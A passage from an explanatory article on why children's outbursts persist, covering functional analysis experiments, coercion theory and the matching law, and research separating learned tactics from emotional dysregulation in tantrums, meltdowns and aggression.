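Early experiments tested one possible reward at a time. In 1965 Lovaas and colleagues showed that a nine-year-old girl injured herself more when adults responded with sympathetic comments, and less when the comments stopped. In 1976 Carr and colleagues studied a boy who injured himself when adults gave him instructions. He did so less when an adult said "Okay, let's go", which usually meant the instructions were over, but not when the adult said "The sky is blue".

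In 1982 Iwata and colleagues combined several tests in one experiment with nine children and adolescents who injured themselves. Each participant went through four conditions, which alternated in 15-minute sessions over several days. Later researchers added a condition to test access to objects as a reward.

| Condition | Situation | What follows the behaviour | Reward tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The adult tells the child to play with some toys, then turns to other work | The adult immediately comments on the behaviour and briefly touches the child | Attention |
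| Demands | The adult gives the child difficult learning tasks and prompts the child to do them | The adult stops the task and turns away for 30 seconds | Escape |
| Objects (added later) | The adult takes away a favourite object | The adult gives it back for a short time | Access to objects |
| Alone | The child is in an empty room | Nothing | The sensation that the behaviour produces |
| Play (control) | The child has toys, no tasks, and attention every 30 seconds | Nothing | None |

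The attention, demand and object conditions each make the child want something, which the child can get through the behaviour. In the play condition, the child already has toys and attention and faces no demands, so the child has little to gain from the behaviour. If the behaviour is most frequent in the alone condition, the sensation it produces probably maintains it, which behaviour analysts call automatic reinforcement. Such behaviour is not a learned tactic, because it does not depend on how other people respond.

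Most of the nine participants injured themselves consistently more in one condition than in the others, but that condition differed between participants. Neither the form nor the severity of the behaviour showed what was rewarding it. Two children can slap their own faces in the same way, one to bring an adult closer and the other to make the adult go away.

These sessions deliberately reward behaviour that can cause injury. To reduce the risk, researchers may test a milder behaviour that reliably comes before the dangerous one. They may also stop each session when the behaviour first occurs and measure how long that took.

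### An invented example

Mia is an invented seven-year-old who screams in class. Her teacher comes over nearly every time, so the staff think that Mia wants attention. But the teacher's visit also interrupts Mia's work, so nobody can tell from the classroom notes whether attention or escape is the reward. A behaviour analyst runs four ten-minute sessions of each condition, with these invented results:

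| Condition | Screams in each session | Total | Screams per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Demands | 5, 9, 11, 11 | 36 | 0.90 |
| Objects | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Alone | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Play | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.10 |

Mia screamed nine times as often in the demand condition as in the play condition. The true difference is even larger, because each scream got her a 30-second break, so her 36 screams removed 18 of the 40 minutes of work. If she never screamed during a break, she screamed 36 times in 22 minutes of work, or about 1.6 times a minute. She screamed only four more times in the attention condition than in the play condition, which could easily be chance.

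These results suggest that Mia screams to escape tasks, but they do not establish it. The demand and play conditions differ in their tasks as well as in the consequences of screaming, and hard tasks might make Mia scream from frustration even if screaming gained her nothing. The behaviour analyst Gregory Hanley has criticised the standard method because its control condition differs from the test conditions in several ways. His own version keeps the situation the same and removes only the contingency, which is the link between the behaviour and its reward.

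Mia's analyst can do something similar by keeping the tasks the same and giving her nine breaks a session, her average so far, on a timer instead of after screams. Her rate falls to 0.2 screams a minute, then returns to 0.8 when screams bring breaks again. Because the tasks and the amount of rest haven't changed, the difference almost certainly comes from whether the breaks depend on screaming. Mia's screaming is therefore a learned tactic for escaping work, whatever she feels about the work.

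Real results can be almost as clear. *Effectiveness of a Brief Functional Analysis and Functional Communication Training* describes remote assessments of three children. One, Sasmita, averaged six instances of difficult behaviour per demand session and had none in the attention or play sessions. Another, Daniel, averaged ten in demand sessions and five in attention sessions, which suggests that both attention and escape from demands maintained his behaviour.

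### What the experiments usually find

Escape from demands is the most common single reward in the large collections of cases. *The functions of self-injurious behavior* (1994) summarises assessments of 152 people with developmental disabilities, which took 6.5 hours on average. A 2003 review by Hanley and colleagues, described in the history of the method, examined 536 graphs of results. Two smaller, more recent samples come from *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma* and *Factors Associated With Restraint Application in Children and Adolescents*.

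| Sample | Escape | Attention / objects | Sensation | Several rewards | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people who injured themselves | 38% | 26% together | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| 536 results in the 2003 review | about 35% | 25% / 10% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| 21 young people with developmental disorders and trauma | 43% | 24% / 24% | 0% | counted under each reward | 29% |
| Young people with severe behaviour, some of them restrained | 16% | 16% / 29% | not given | 24% | 3% |

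The proportions depend on who is in the sample. They also come from people whose behaviour was serious enough for specialists to see them, and journals may prefer to publish clear results. The proportions are therefore a poor guide to why an average child screams in a shop.

Researchers now more often find that a behaviour has several rewards. Melanson and Fahmie (2023), in *Functional analysis of problem behavior*, collected 1,333 results from a decade of studies. Of the clear results, 39% pointed to more than one reward, most often escape combined with access to objects. Part of the increase may come from how researchers count. If a child screams to get attention and hits to end a task, an analyst who counts both together would find one "behaviour" with two rewards.

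Hanley's version of the method often combines several rewards on purpose. If parents say that a tantrum usually gets their son out of homework and back to his tablet, the test gives him both. This copies life at home and is quick, taking a median of about 75 minutes including the interview. But a positive result doesn't show whether he would have a tantrum for the tablet alone.

The experiment can also create the effect it is meant to detect. According to a 2013 review by Beavers and colleagues, testing whether access to objects rewards the behaviour, without a prior reason to suspect that it does, produced false positives. This is probably because a child who has never screamed for a tablet can learn within a few sessions that screaming brings one. The duration of the reward matters too. Fisher and colleagues found that difficult behaviour was most common in the condition with the longest-lasting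 reward, and that the differences largely disappeared when all the rewards lasted equally long. The type of attention can also affect the result. In a study by Piazza and colleagues, reprimands were more effective rewards than praise for both participants.

Rare behaviours are difficult to test. Six of the 21 analyses in the sample with trauma gave unclear results, often because the behaviour hardly occurred during the sessions. Even long assessments are likely to miss very rare behaviour. A child who has one violent outburst a fortnight has about one every 168 waking hours, so three hours of sessions would include 0.018 outbursts on average. If the test conditions made outbursts ten times as likely, the analyst would still have only about a one in six chance of seeing any.

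### How a parent learns to give in

The adult in a functional analysis follows a script, but a parent at home gives in for other reasons. Coercion theory, which is the basis for the coercive cycle, tries to explain them. The psychologist Gerald Patterson and his colleagues at the Oregon Social Learning Center developed it from hundreds of observations of families. They had begun in nursery schools, where they saw that aggressive children often won because their victims cried, gave up a toy or left.

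Granic and Patterson (2006), in *Toward a Comprehensive Model of Antisocial Development*, describe how the same thing happens at home. With a boy who is playing a video game, the cycle might go like this:

1. The mother tells him, in an irritated voice, to stop playing and tidy up. This is unpleasant for him.
2. He whines. This is unpleasant for her.
3. She repeats the demand more angrily, and he starts to shout. Neither has won anything yet.
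4. She drops the demand. Its disappearance negatively reinforces his shouting.
5. He stops shouting. The quiet negatively reinforces her giving in.

Next time, he is likely to shout sooner and she to give in sooner. If she had also given him a sweet to quiet him, she would have positively reinforced the shouting, as in the shop. *Reciprocity and coercion*, an early statement of the theory, describes this version, in which the person who coerces gains something and the person who complies gains relief.

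The mother learns to give in even though it makes her life harder, because the relief comes within seconds while the extra shouting comes days later. Holding out makes the next few minutes worse and helps only if she keeps it up. Her contingency may be stronger than her son's. If giving in brings quiet within a minute 95% of the time and holding out does so 10% of the time, the difference is 0.85, compared with 0.3 for the child in the shop. With the same learning rule and a learning rate of 1, she would go from giving in 5% of the time to 95% in about 58 quarrels, while the child needed 166 visits for the same change.

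Some families give a child many chances to practise difficult behaviour. In families referred to clinics, Patterson and colleagues found that an aggressive child is likely to face an unpleasant, usually minor, intrusion from a family member at least once every three minutes. Sometimes the mother wins by shouting until her son obeys. His obedience reinforces her shouting, and both of them learn that being louder can get them what they want.

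### Relative pay-off

A boy may shout a lot even if shouting rarely works, provided that everything else works even less often. Behaviour analysts describe this with the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after experiments with pigeons that could peck either of two keys. Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *Matching Law Tutorial for Practitioners*, give it as:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

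B₁ and B₂ are the rates of two behaviours, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reinforcement each brings. Each behaviour's share of the combined rate of behaviour should match its share of the reinforcement.

For family quarrels, researchers can replace R₁ and R₂ with the probability that each tactic ends the conflict. In an invented example, a mother backs down after 12 of her son's 24 bouts of shouting (50%) and 6 of his 30 calm objections (20%). The relative reward for shouting is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%, so matching predicts that he will come to shout in about 71% of such exchanges, up from 44% (24 of 54) at present. A second mother also backs down 50% of the time when her son shouts, but she backs down after 75% of his calm objections, so the relative reward for shouting is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. An observer who measured only how often shouting worked would find no difference between the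 two families.

In *Individual differences in social aggression*, Snyder and Patterson (1995) tested this prediction by observing ten aggressive and ten nonaggressive boys with their mothers for ten hours each. They calculated how likely each mother had been, during an earlier period, to end a conflict after each of her son's tactics. How well a tactic had worked relative to the boy's others was significantly correlated with how often he chose it later. The mothers' choices similarly depended on which of their tactics had led their sons to stop. The two groups also differed in how likely mother and son were to reward each other's aggressive tactics.

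This is better evidence than a link between aggressive children and lenient mothers, because the researchers compared specific tactics and first measured how well each one worked. But 20 pairs is a small sample, and the researchers didn't change how well the tactics worked. A boy whose shouting is especially hard to bear might win more often and shout more often, even if winning taught him nothing.

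In an experiment described by Reed and Kaplan, Borrero and colleagues varied how often they rewarded problem behaviour and appropriate behaviour in children with developmental disabilities, and found that the children's behaviour could be described by matching. The experiment used the controlled rewards of functional analysis to test coercion theory's prediction. It leaves open whether the less regular rewards that parents give at home have the same effect.

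Matching is often imperfect. When Reed and Martens let students choose between easy and difficult maths problems, the students favoured the easy ones more than the rewards alone would predict. A child who finds it hard to speak may similarly prefer screaming to asking, even if asking works slightly more often.

The matching law also predicts that a child will keep using both polite requests and screaming, whereas the simple learner in the shop would eventually scream almost every time because screaming always had the better odds. Herrnstein's pigeons had a reason to use both keys. Rewards became available on each key after unpredictable delays, so an occasional peck at the poorer key could collect one that was waiting. Similarly, a parent who has refused several polite requests may feel it is time to grant one, which would give the child a reason to keep asking.

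### Later tests of coercion theory

Later studies have extended the theory to other ages and relationships, but few have measured the reward itself. *Coercive family processes* found that Patterson's model fitted data on five-year-old girls and boys similarly well. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether measures are correlated in the way a model predicts. This method can support the overall pattern, but it does not test whether giving in to a child makes the child more aggressive.

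The evidence from toddlers is less clear. *The Emergence of Parent–Child Coercive Processes in Toddlerhood* (2015) followed 310 boys from low-income families from 18 to 24 months of age. Boys with more negative emotions at 18 months tended to be more disruptive later, especially if their mothers had used more negative control. But the mothers of these more negative boys became less controlling over the six months, which the researchers had not expected. These mothers may have been learning to back down, as coercion theory would predict, or finding gentler ways to handle a difficult child. An observer might not be able to distinguish the two without recording whether the mother dropped her demands after the boy protested.

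*An emotion-focused extension of coercion theory* (2024) proposes that the parent's own emotion reinforces giving in. On this view, a mother who gives in escapes her own distress as well as the child's noise, and the more distressed she is, the greater her relief.

*Mothers' Aversion Sensitivity and Reciprocal Negativity in Mother–Child Interactions* (2022) provides some evidence that this distress matters. Over two years, researchers repeatedly observed 319 recently divorced mothers arguing with their children, aged four to 11. They ranked 47 kinds of child behaviour by unpleasantness and measured how steeply each mother's negative emotion rose as the behaviour got worse. Changes in this sensitivity were associated with how coercive exchanges started, how long they lasted, how often they occurred and whether the mother tended to end them. Comparing each mother with herself over time rules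 out stable differences between families as the explanation, but stress at work could still make a mother both more sensitive and more argumentative.

Some coercive quarrels end without anyone giving in. Granic and Patterson distinguish a permissive pattern, in which the parent responds pleasantly to a hostile child, from mutual hostility. In a study by Granic and Lamey, children with behaviour problems and their parents discussed a disagreement for four minutes, until a loud knock on the door signalled that they had two minutes to finish. After the knock, pairs tended to settle into the permissive pattern if the child was only aggressive, and to become hostile to each other if the child also had problems such as anxiety. The parent's giving in can explain the child's behaviour in the permissive pattern, but it is a weaker explanation when nobody gives in. Snyder, Schrepferman and St. Peter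 have compared reward with emotional escalation as explanations of children's behaviour.

In the newest direct test of reward, *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) filmed 209 teenage couples and coded their behaviour in five-second intervals. They counted it as negative reinforcement when one partner became hostile and the other then stopped being hostile. Teenagers whose partners tended to back down in this way were slightly more aggressive towards them, both psychologically and physically. Answering hostility with hostility was not significantly related to aggression, which suggests that backing down matters in its own right. But backing down accounted for only about 2% of the differences in aggression, and the researchers measured everything at one time, so partners may have learned to back down because of the aggression.

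### Temperament and the direction of influence

The same uncertainty applies to parents and children. According to *Annual Research Review*, babies who are irritable and hard to soothe can exhaust their parents, who may become harsher, less warm and less consistent. A child's temperament could therefore lead to both the child's shouting and the parents' giving in. The two would then be correlated across families even if no child had learned from a parent giving in.

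Studies of change within families largely avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Speyer and colleagues describe a study by Besemer and colleagues of 503 parents and sons, assessed eight times at six-month intervals. Changes in parenting did not predict changes in the boys' behaviour problems, or the reverse. Another study, of 199 preschoolers with many conduct problems, found some effects in both directions. Besemer's results count against the idea that parenting in general drives such problems from one six-month period to the next. They are weaker evidence against the coercive cycle, because they concern punishment, involvement and communication rather than whether parents give in.

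Sometimes it is mainly the child who influences the parent. *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* cites a study in which adolescent girls' problem behaviour predicted a later fall in the support and control they felt from their parents, but the parenting did not predict the behaviour.

Comparing how the same child behaves with two adults can help. If a boy shouts at his father, who gives in, but not at his mother, who doesn't, his temperament alone cannot explain the difference, because it is the same with both. His mother may also ask less of him, however, so a fair comparison would have both parents make the same demands. If they then swapped responses and he began shouting at his mother instead of his father, reward would be by far the best explanation.

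## Telling a learned tactic from a loss of emotional control

Many parents want to know whether their child has learned a tactic or has difficulty controlling the strength, length or expression of emotions, which psychologists call emotional dysregulation. A boy who shouts only at the parent who gives in may still be furious when he shouts. Evidence that reward maintains his shouting does not show that he is calm or that he could stop if he chose to.

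Popular advice tells parents that a tantrum has a goal and an audience, while a meltdown has neither. "Tantrums need an audience", according to Autism Awareness Centre's *Tantrum vs Autistic Meltdown*. Checklists such as Language Advisor's *Meltdown vs Tantrum* (2024) turn this rule into signs for parents to look for. By these signs, a child having a tantrum watches for a reaction, avoids getting hurt and may stop after getting what they want, while a child having a meltdown does none of these things and has no control.

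In Understood's *How to tell the difference between tantrums and meltdowns*, the psychologist Andrew Kahn points out that tantrums and meltdowns are not clinical categories, although he thinks many parents find the distinction helpful. Medical definitions of a tantrum can also leave out the child's goal and audience. Sulkes, in *Temper Tantrums* (2025), defines one as an emotional outburst, usually in response to frustration. Even Understood's checklist for separating the two, *How to tell a tantrum from a meltdown*, says that tantrums can turn into meltdowns.

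### Anger and distress in the same tantrum

Potegal and Davidson (2003), in *Temper tantrums in young children*, studied parents' accounts of tantrums in 335 children aged 18 to 60 months. They divided each tantrum into 30-second periods, noted which behaviours occurred in each, and used principal component analysis to find groups of behaviours that tended to occur together.

Angry behaviours, such as stamping, hitting and screaming, formed three groups of increasing intensity. Whining, crying and seeking comfort formed a separate group, which the researchers called distress. Another component contrasted dropping to the floor with running away, perhaps because some children tend to submit and others to escape. Among older children, high-intensity anger was less common and low-intensity anger was more common.

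The second part of *Temper tantrums in young children*, co-written by Michael Kosorok, reports that anger rose quickly, peaked at or near the start of a tantrum and then declined, while crying and comfort-seeking slowly became more likely. Tantrums most commonly lasted between 30 seconds and a minute, and 75% lasted five minutes or less.

A child who screams for a sweet in the first minute of a tantrum may want a hug by the fourth. This is a problem for the popular rule that a child who looks round for a parent is using a tactic, because a distressed child has as much reason to look for a parent as one who is trying to get something.

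The study also found that when the child stamped or dropped to the floor in the first 30 seconds, tantrums tended to be shorter and parents were less likely to intervene. Intervening may prolong a tantrum, or a short tantrum may end before a parent can do anything, but which of these is true cannot be determined from the accounts.

Parents' memories may also make a tantrum seem more orderly than it was. Nursery World's *Study analyses children's tantrums* describes a later analysis of 100 recordings made with microphones sewn into the children's clothes. Sadness seemed to be present throughout, with bursts of yelling and screaming. This supports treating anger and sadness as separate, but not the common belief that a tantrum has an angry stage followed by a sad one.

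A child's behaviour can also change during a tantrum without any change of strategy. *Statistical modeling of the time course of tantrum anger* (2009) presents a model in which one hidden variable, the intensity of the child's anger, determines how likely each of eight angry behaviours is. Some are most likely when anger is low and others when it is high. If stamping goes with mild anger and screaming with strong anger, a child whose anger rises and falls will stamp, scream and then stamp again. A parent who came in during the screaming might think the child went back to stamping in response, when the child's anger was only subsiding.

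Later studies found the same two emotions in other groups of children. Giesbrecht, Miller and Müller (2010), in *The anger-distress model of temper tantrums*, found that anger and distress were separate but overlapping in a community sample of preschoolers. *Understanding Phasic Irritability* (2021) tested the model on 86 outpatients aged five to nine whose outbursts were severe enough to impair their lives. Their behaviour fitted three factors: high anger, low anger and distress. Each factor was associated differently with irritability, behaviour problems and emotional problems such as anxiety.

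The balance between anger and distress may also help with diagnosis. According to *Tantrums, Emotion Reactions and Their EEG Correlates in Childhood Benign Rolandic Epilepsy*, child psychiatric inpatients with anxiety diagnoses showed less anger and more distress in their "rages" than other inpatients. These studies are good evidence that tantrums express real emotion, but none of them varied what happened after an outburst, so they don't show whether reward makes the next one more likely.

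How often a child has tantrums is also a poor guide to whether they were learned through reward. *Daily or Severe Tantrums May Point to Mental Health Issues*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports a survey of the parents of almost 1,500 children aged three to five. More than 80% of the children had had a tantrum in the past month, but fewer than 10% had one every day. Daily tantrums are unusual at this age and may be a reason to seek help, but a child could have them because of an emotional disorder, because a parent gives in every day, or both.

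In the same survey, 56% of the children had tantrums with their parents and 36% with another adult, such as a teacher. Parents may give in more often than teachers, but they also spend more time with the child and are the people the child most wants comfort from. For 26% of the children, parents reported tantrums "out of the blue". A reward could still maintain these tantrums, because a parent who sees no trigger may miss what the child gains afterwards.

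### Meltdowns described by autistic people

Most of what researchers know about autistic people's experiences comes from parents and professionals, as *Describing the communication of autistic people during experiences of distress* points out. Two small studies asked autistic people themselves about meltdowns.

In *What I Wish You Knew*, Phung, Penner and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight autistic people aged 8 to 18. One compared a meltdown to being "a passenger on a ride of destruction". Others described tunnel vision, fast breathing, tense muscles and a fuzzy memory of what had happened. Several had tried to stay calm. Their meltdowns often followed a build-up of schoolwork, a sudden change of plan or too much noise.

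Some people who described their meltdowns were well aware of others at the time. One felt embarrassed because the rest of the class could not learn. Another hated being alone and knew that adults were just outside, blocking the door. These accounts contradict the idea that a person in a meltdown takes no interest in how others react.

*The lived experience of meltdowns for autistic adults* (2023) reports on meltdowns in 32 adults. Most felt overwhelmed by information, by their senses or by social and emotional stress. They had trouble thinking and remembering, and often did not feel like themselves. They tried to stay in control, and to be alone if they felt a meltdown coming. They also described meltdowns as a way to release extreme emotion.

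Such reports are the best available evidence of what a meltdown feels like, and they make it very hard to believe that meltdowns are generally an act. They are weaker evidence about reward, because people can learn from a consequence without noticing it. The feeling of release could reinforce a meltdown without making it a learned tactic. Other people's responses could also reinforce it. One young person in Phung's study described being exhausted and having an assistant keep insisting on work, until the young person "just lost it". If the assistant had then dropped the demand, the relief could have made another meltdown more likely in the same situation, even if the exhaustion was real.

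### What the checklist signs are worth

A sign is useful only if it is more common when reward maintains the behaviour than when reward does not. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far the sign should change an observer's mind. To take invented figures, suppose that 90% of children whose outbursts are maintained by reward look round at their parents, and that 70% of other children do. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. A parent who thought there was a 50% chance that reward played a part should raise that to about 56% after seeing the child look round.

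Looking round is probably a weak sign of a learned tactic, because many distressed children seek comfort. Kahn suggests a stronger test, in which the parent makes sure the child is safe and then leaves the room. He describes a six-year-old boy who dropped to the floor screaming at bedtime. Every night his parents spent 20 to 30 minutes coaxing him, and eventually lay down with him until he slept. One evening they moved to where they could see him but he could not see them. Within seconds he looked up, went to find them, dropped to the floor and started screaming again.

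Kahn concludes that only the parents' attention kept the tantrum going. His test is better than watching for a glance, because the parents changed something and the boy's behaviour changed twice. But a boy who is afraid of sleeping alone would also go looking for his parents and cry when he found them. The parents' nightly response also gave him comfort and a later bedtime, not just attention. In a better test, the parents would stay in view and give him the same amount of attention on a timer. If he screamed much less over several evenings, attention that depended on screaming would be the likely reward.

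Stopping when the demand is met is an even weaker sign of a learned tactic. Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026), in *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, treat anger as an emotion that drives infants to obtain or regain something. On this view, anger is directed at a goal before anyone has rewarded it. A baby who cries when somebody takes a toy, and stops when the toy comes back, may no longer have a reason to be angry. Most tantrums also end within five minutes, so a child who gets a sweet after three might have stopped soon anyway.

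Understood's *The difference between tantrums and meltdowns* notes that meltdowns may end when there is less for the senses to take in. A child who screams at a loud hand dryer and stops when someone turns it off has got what he or she wanted, as in a tantrum, so the episode would fit the checklists' descriptions of both. *Upsetting experiences in the lives of neurodivergent young people* similarly describes autistic adolescents whose need to reduce stimulation could look like an attempt to control others.

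Whether people avoid hurting themselves is a poor guide to whether their behaviour is a learned tactic, because people can learn to injure themselves. In the assessments of 152 people described earlier, escape, attention or access to objects maintained self-injury in about 64% of cases. Being careful also doesn't prove that a child is calm. One of the young people in Phung's study wanted to kick and throw things when frustrated, and kicked a football against a wall to avoid hurting anyone.

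Language Advisor's checklist also assumes that a child having a tantrum is in control the whole time, but a person can lose control partway through. *Behavioral features in Prader-Willi syndrome (PWS)* describes outbursts in people with this rare genetic condition, during which they often repeat a question more and more loudly. Someone may be able to distract them early on, but later they cannot stop, and they often express regret afterwards. An observer might call the same outburst a tantrum if they saw only the questions, or a meltdown if they arrived later.

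### Angry aggression and aggression for gain

Psychologists who study aggression similarly distinguish reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, from proactive aggression, a way to obtain something or dominate someone. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Distinction between Reactive and Proactive Aggression*, Polman, Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2007) trace reactive aggression to frustration, and proactive aggression to learning from rewards and from other people's example. If every aggressive act were clearly one or the other, an observer could tell a loss of control from a learned tactic by checking whether the child was angry.

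Polman and colleagues combined 51 studies with 17,965 participants to measure how strongly reactive and proactive aggression are correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean that a child's reactive score doesn't help predict their proactive score, and 1 would mean that it predicts it perfectly. The average was .64, but individual studies ranged from −.10 to .89, mostly because they measured aggression in different ways.

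| Method | Number of studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 40 | .70 |
| Competitive game | 4 | .45 |
| Direct observation | 7 | .20 |

In a pinball game used to measure aggression, a child plays against an unseen opponent. One button tilts the opponent's machine, which may help the child win, so researchers count pressing it as proactive aggression. Another plays an unpleasant noise to the opponent, which brings the child no advantage, and pressing it counts as reactive aggression. Polman and colleagues doubt that the game is a good measure of real aggression, since the rules allow both actions.

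Questionnaires probably exaggerate the correlation between using aggression as a tactic and lashing out when provoked. On one widely used questionnaire, teachers report whether a child "uses physical force to dominate" and whether the child strikes back when teased. Both items involve physical aggression, so a teacher who often sees a child hit others may give high scores on both without considering why the child does it. In a study by Price and Dodge, the correlation was .83 in teachers' questionnaires but .05 in direct observation of the same children.

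Questionnaires also measure how a person generally behaves, whereas observers record individual acts. A girl who hits back in anger one day and calmly pushes a classmate off a swing the next would score high on both kinds of aggression in a questionnaire, even though an observer could easily tell the two acts apart. The observational figure is limited because all seven results came from three research projects with children no older than nine.

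Polman and colleagues think observers can infer the function of an aggressive act from what happens before, during and after it. They are probably too optimistic about identifying reward this way, because the research on functional analysis found that notes on what precedes and follows a behaviour predict experimental results poorly.

Emotion differs between reactive and proactive aggression. Hubbard, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression*, filmed 158 nine-year-olds working in pairs and coded their emotions second by second. About a year later, the children played video games against virtual peers, which gave them chances to be aggressive. More reactively aggressive children had shown more anger, anxiety and even happiness on at least one of the earlier tasks. More proactively aggressive children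 had shown less happiness and more neutral expressions.

Because the two measurements were a year apart, these results concern how emotional the children generally were, not how they felt while being aggressive. An earlier experiment that Hubbard and colleagues describe came closer to measuring feelings during aggression. Researchers measured children's bodily arousal while they had the chance to damage a virtual peer's drawing. Children whose skin conducted less electricity, a sign of low arousal, showed more proactive aggression. Reactive aggression was related to arousal in a more complicated way that depended on how the children's heart rate varied with their breathing.

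Calm aggression is some evidence that a child is after a reward, but anger is not evidence against a learned tactic. When a boy shouts because his mother tells him to stop playing and tidy up, he is reacting angrily to a provocation. If she then drops the demand, his shouting also gets him out of tidying up. The definition of reactive aggression covers the provocation and the anger, neither of which determines whether getting his way will make him shout again.

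To test whether there are two kinds of aggressive children, van Dijk, Hubbard and colleagues (2021) used a questionnaire that avoids some of the earlier problems (*Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?*). Teachers first rated how often a child was aggressive, then separately rated the reasons, such as anger or pleasure. The researchers classed a child as mainly reactive or mainly proactive if one motive was more than 1.5 times as strong as the other.

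| Sample | Mainly reactive | Mainly proactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228 schoolchildren aged 10–13 | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| 115 boys aged 8–13 in special education | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| 123 psychiatric outpatients aged 6–8 | 62% | 16% | 22% |

The results support a difference of degree between the reactive and proactive groups. Models that gave each group a single motive fitted worse in every sample, and the groups differed on only a few of the other measures, such as bullying and empathy. In the two clinical samples, not all the statistics favoured a separate proactive group. Teachers also judged the children's motives from the outside, so a child in the "mainly reactive" group could still be learning from the results of angry outbursts.

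### Reward and dysregulation as joint predictors

The most direct evidence on whether reward and dysregulation both matter comes from a study of 57 boys aged 8 to 13 with serious behaviour problems, all referred for treatment. In *Origins of antisocial behavior*, Snyder, Schrepferman and St. Peter (1997) examined how much each boy's family negatively reinforced his aggression and how poorly he regulated his emotions during family interaction.

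Boys whose aggression received more negative reinforcement were more irritable towards their parents and siblings, as were boys with more emotional dysregulation. Reinforcement and dysregulation both reliably predicted antisocial behaviour two years later, which Snyder and colleagues measured by combining arrests, disciplinary incidents at school and placement outside the home. They suggest that the two play complementary roles, each encouraging a boy to deal with conflict by coercion.

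The finding that reward and poor emotional control both predict outcomes is a strong reason not to dismiss one explanation because the other has support. A clinician who found that a boy's parents gave in to his aggression would still have reason to ask about his emotional control, and vice versa. The finding is weaker evidence that both processes operate in the same boy. If reward drove the aggression of half the boys and poor emotional control drove that of the other half, both could still predict outcomes across the whole group.

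The study was also small. The researchers did not change either process, so a third factor, such as stress at home, could have contributed to everything they measured. All the boys already had conduct problems, so the results may not apply to milder cases. And arrests and school discipline depend partly on how police and teachers respond to a boy.

### How distress can become a tactic

Haller, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting inhibitory control in youth irritability*, describe how both processes could produce the same outburst. Their example is a child who has to do a chore:

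1. A parent asks the child to do the chore, and the child becomes frustrated.
2. The child fails to hold back an impulse and refuses or yells. This is a failure of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a strong response.
3. If the parent lets the child off, the relief reinforces the outburst.
4. At the next request, the child is more likely to have an outburst, perhaps with less frustration than before.

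Polman and colleagues describe the same route from reactive to proactive aggression, in which some children who lash out in anger learn that it gets them what they want. They expected the two kinds of aggression to be more closely linked in older children, who have had more time to learn this. Across the studies, the strength of the link did not differ significantly with age. This is some evidence against the route being common, though comparing studies of different children is a weaker test than following the same children as they grow up.

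The simple learner from the shop can show how an outburst could be both emotional and learned. Suppose that its probability of screaming depends on its frustration f, on a scale from 0 to 10, as well as on the number θ that reward changes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + θ − 8))

Before any reward, θ is 0. After a period in which screaming often works, θ has risen to 3.

| Frustration | Chance of screaming before reward | Chance of screaming after reward |
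|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 (annoyed) | 5% | 50% |
| 8 (furious) | 50% | 95% |

The rewards lower the amount of frustration needed to set off a scream, but the learner still hardly ever screams when calm. A parent would see a child who screams only when upset and might wrongly conclude that reward had nothing to do with it.

Temperament and reward can also work together, because a child who is easily upset screams more often and so has more chances to learn that screaming works. In the original shop example, where frustration plays no part and the learning rate is 1, a child who starts by screaming on 5% of visits needs about 83 visits to reach the point of screaming on half of them. A more easily upset child who starts at 30% needs only about 12.

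### Irritability and self-control

Irritability is a tendency to become angry. *Transdiagnostic irritability in youth* (de Oliveira, Polanczyk and Sugaya, 2025) distinguishes phasic irritability, which consists of outbursts, from tonic irritability, a persistently angry or grumpy mood. The two often occur together. A child with disruptive mood dysregulation disorder has severe outbursts and an irritable mood between them, in at least two settings, for at least a year. Studies that strictly applied all the diagnostic criteria estimated the disorder's prevalence at 0.82%.

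A child's mood between outbursts can help distinguish a learned tactic from a loss of emotional control. Giving in to a boy's shouting may explain why he shouts when asked to do something, but it does not easily explain why he is also angry during activities he enjoys. Reward could still be making his outbursts more frequent.

De Oliveira and colleagues describe a leading model that treats irritability partly as an abnormal response to perceived threats and partly as an abnormal response to not getting an expected reward. If the model is right, past rewards could affect the emotion as well as the behaviour. A child whose parents usually give in may come to expect it, and so be more frustrated when they refuse. The child's rage would then be real, but would still depend on how the parents had responded before.

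No test of self-control can yet show whether a child could have stopped a particular outburst. Haller and colleagues point out that questionnaires and computer tasks for inhibitory control often agree poorly, and that many of the tasks give unreliable scores. In a typical task, a child has to avoid pressing a button in a calm setting, which is very different from not yelling when a parent turns off a video game. Brain scans cannot show this either. A recent meta-analysis of 30 imaging studies, which de Oliveira and colleagues cite, found no consistent pattern of brain activity linked to irritability.

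When a treatment addresses both learned tactics and loss of emotional control, its success does not identify the cause of the behaviour. Haller and colleagues have developed a treatment in which children practise tolerating frustration while their parents learn to reward calmer responses consistently. Early results are promising, but children could improve because of better self-control, changed rewards or both.

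### Separating the two by experiment

An experiment can vary frustration and reward separately. Mia, the invented seven-year-old from the previous section, screamed much less during hard tasks when her breaks came on a timer. Her analyst could now repeat both conditions with easy tasks. The top row shows the earlier results, and the bottom row shows what the new ones might be:

| Tasks | Breaks after screams | Breaks on a timer |
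|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.80 screams per minute | 0.20 screams per minute |
| Easy | 0.30 screams per minute | 0.05 screams per minute |

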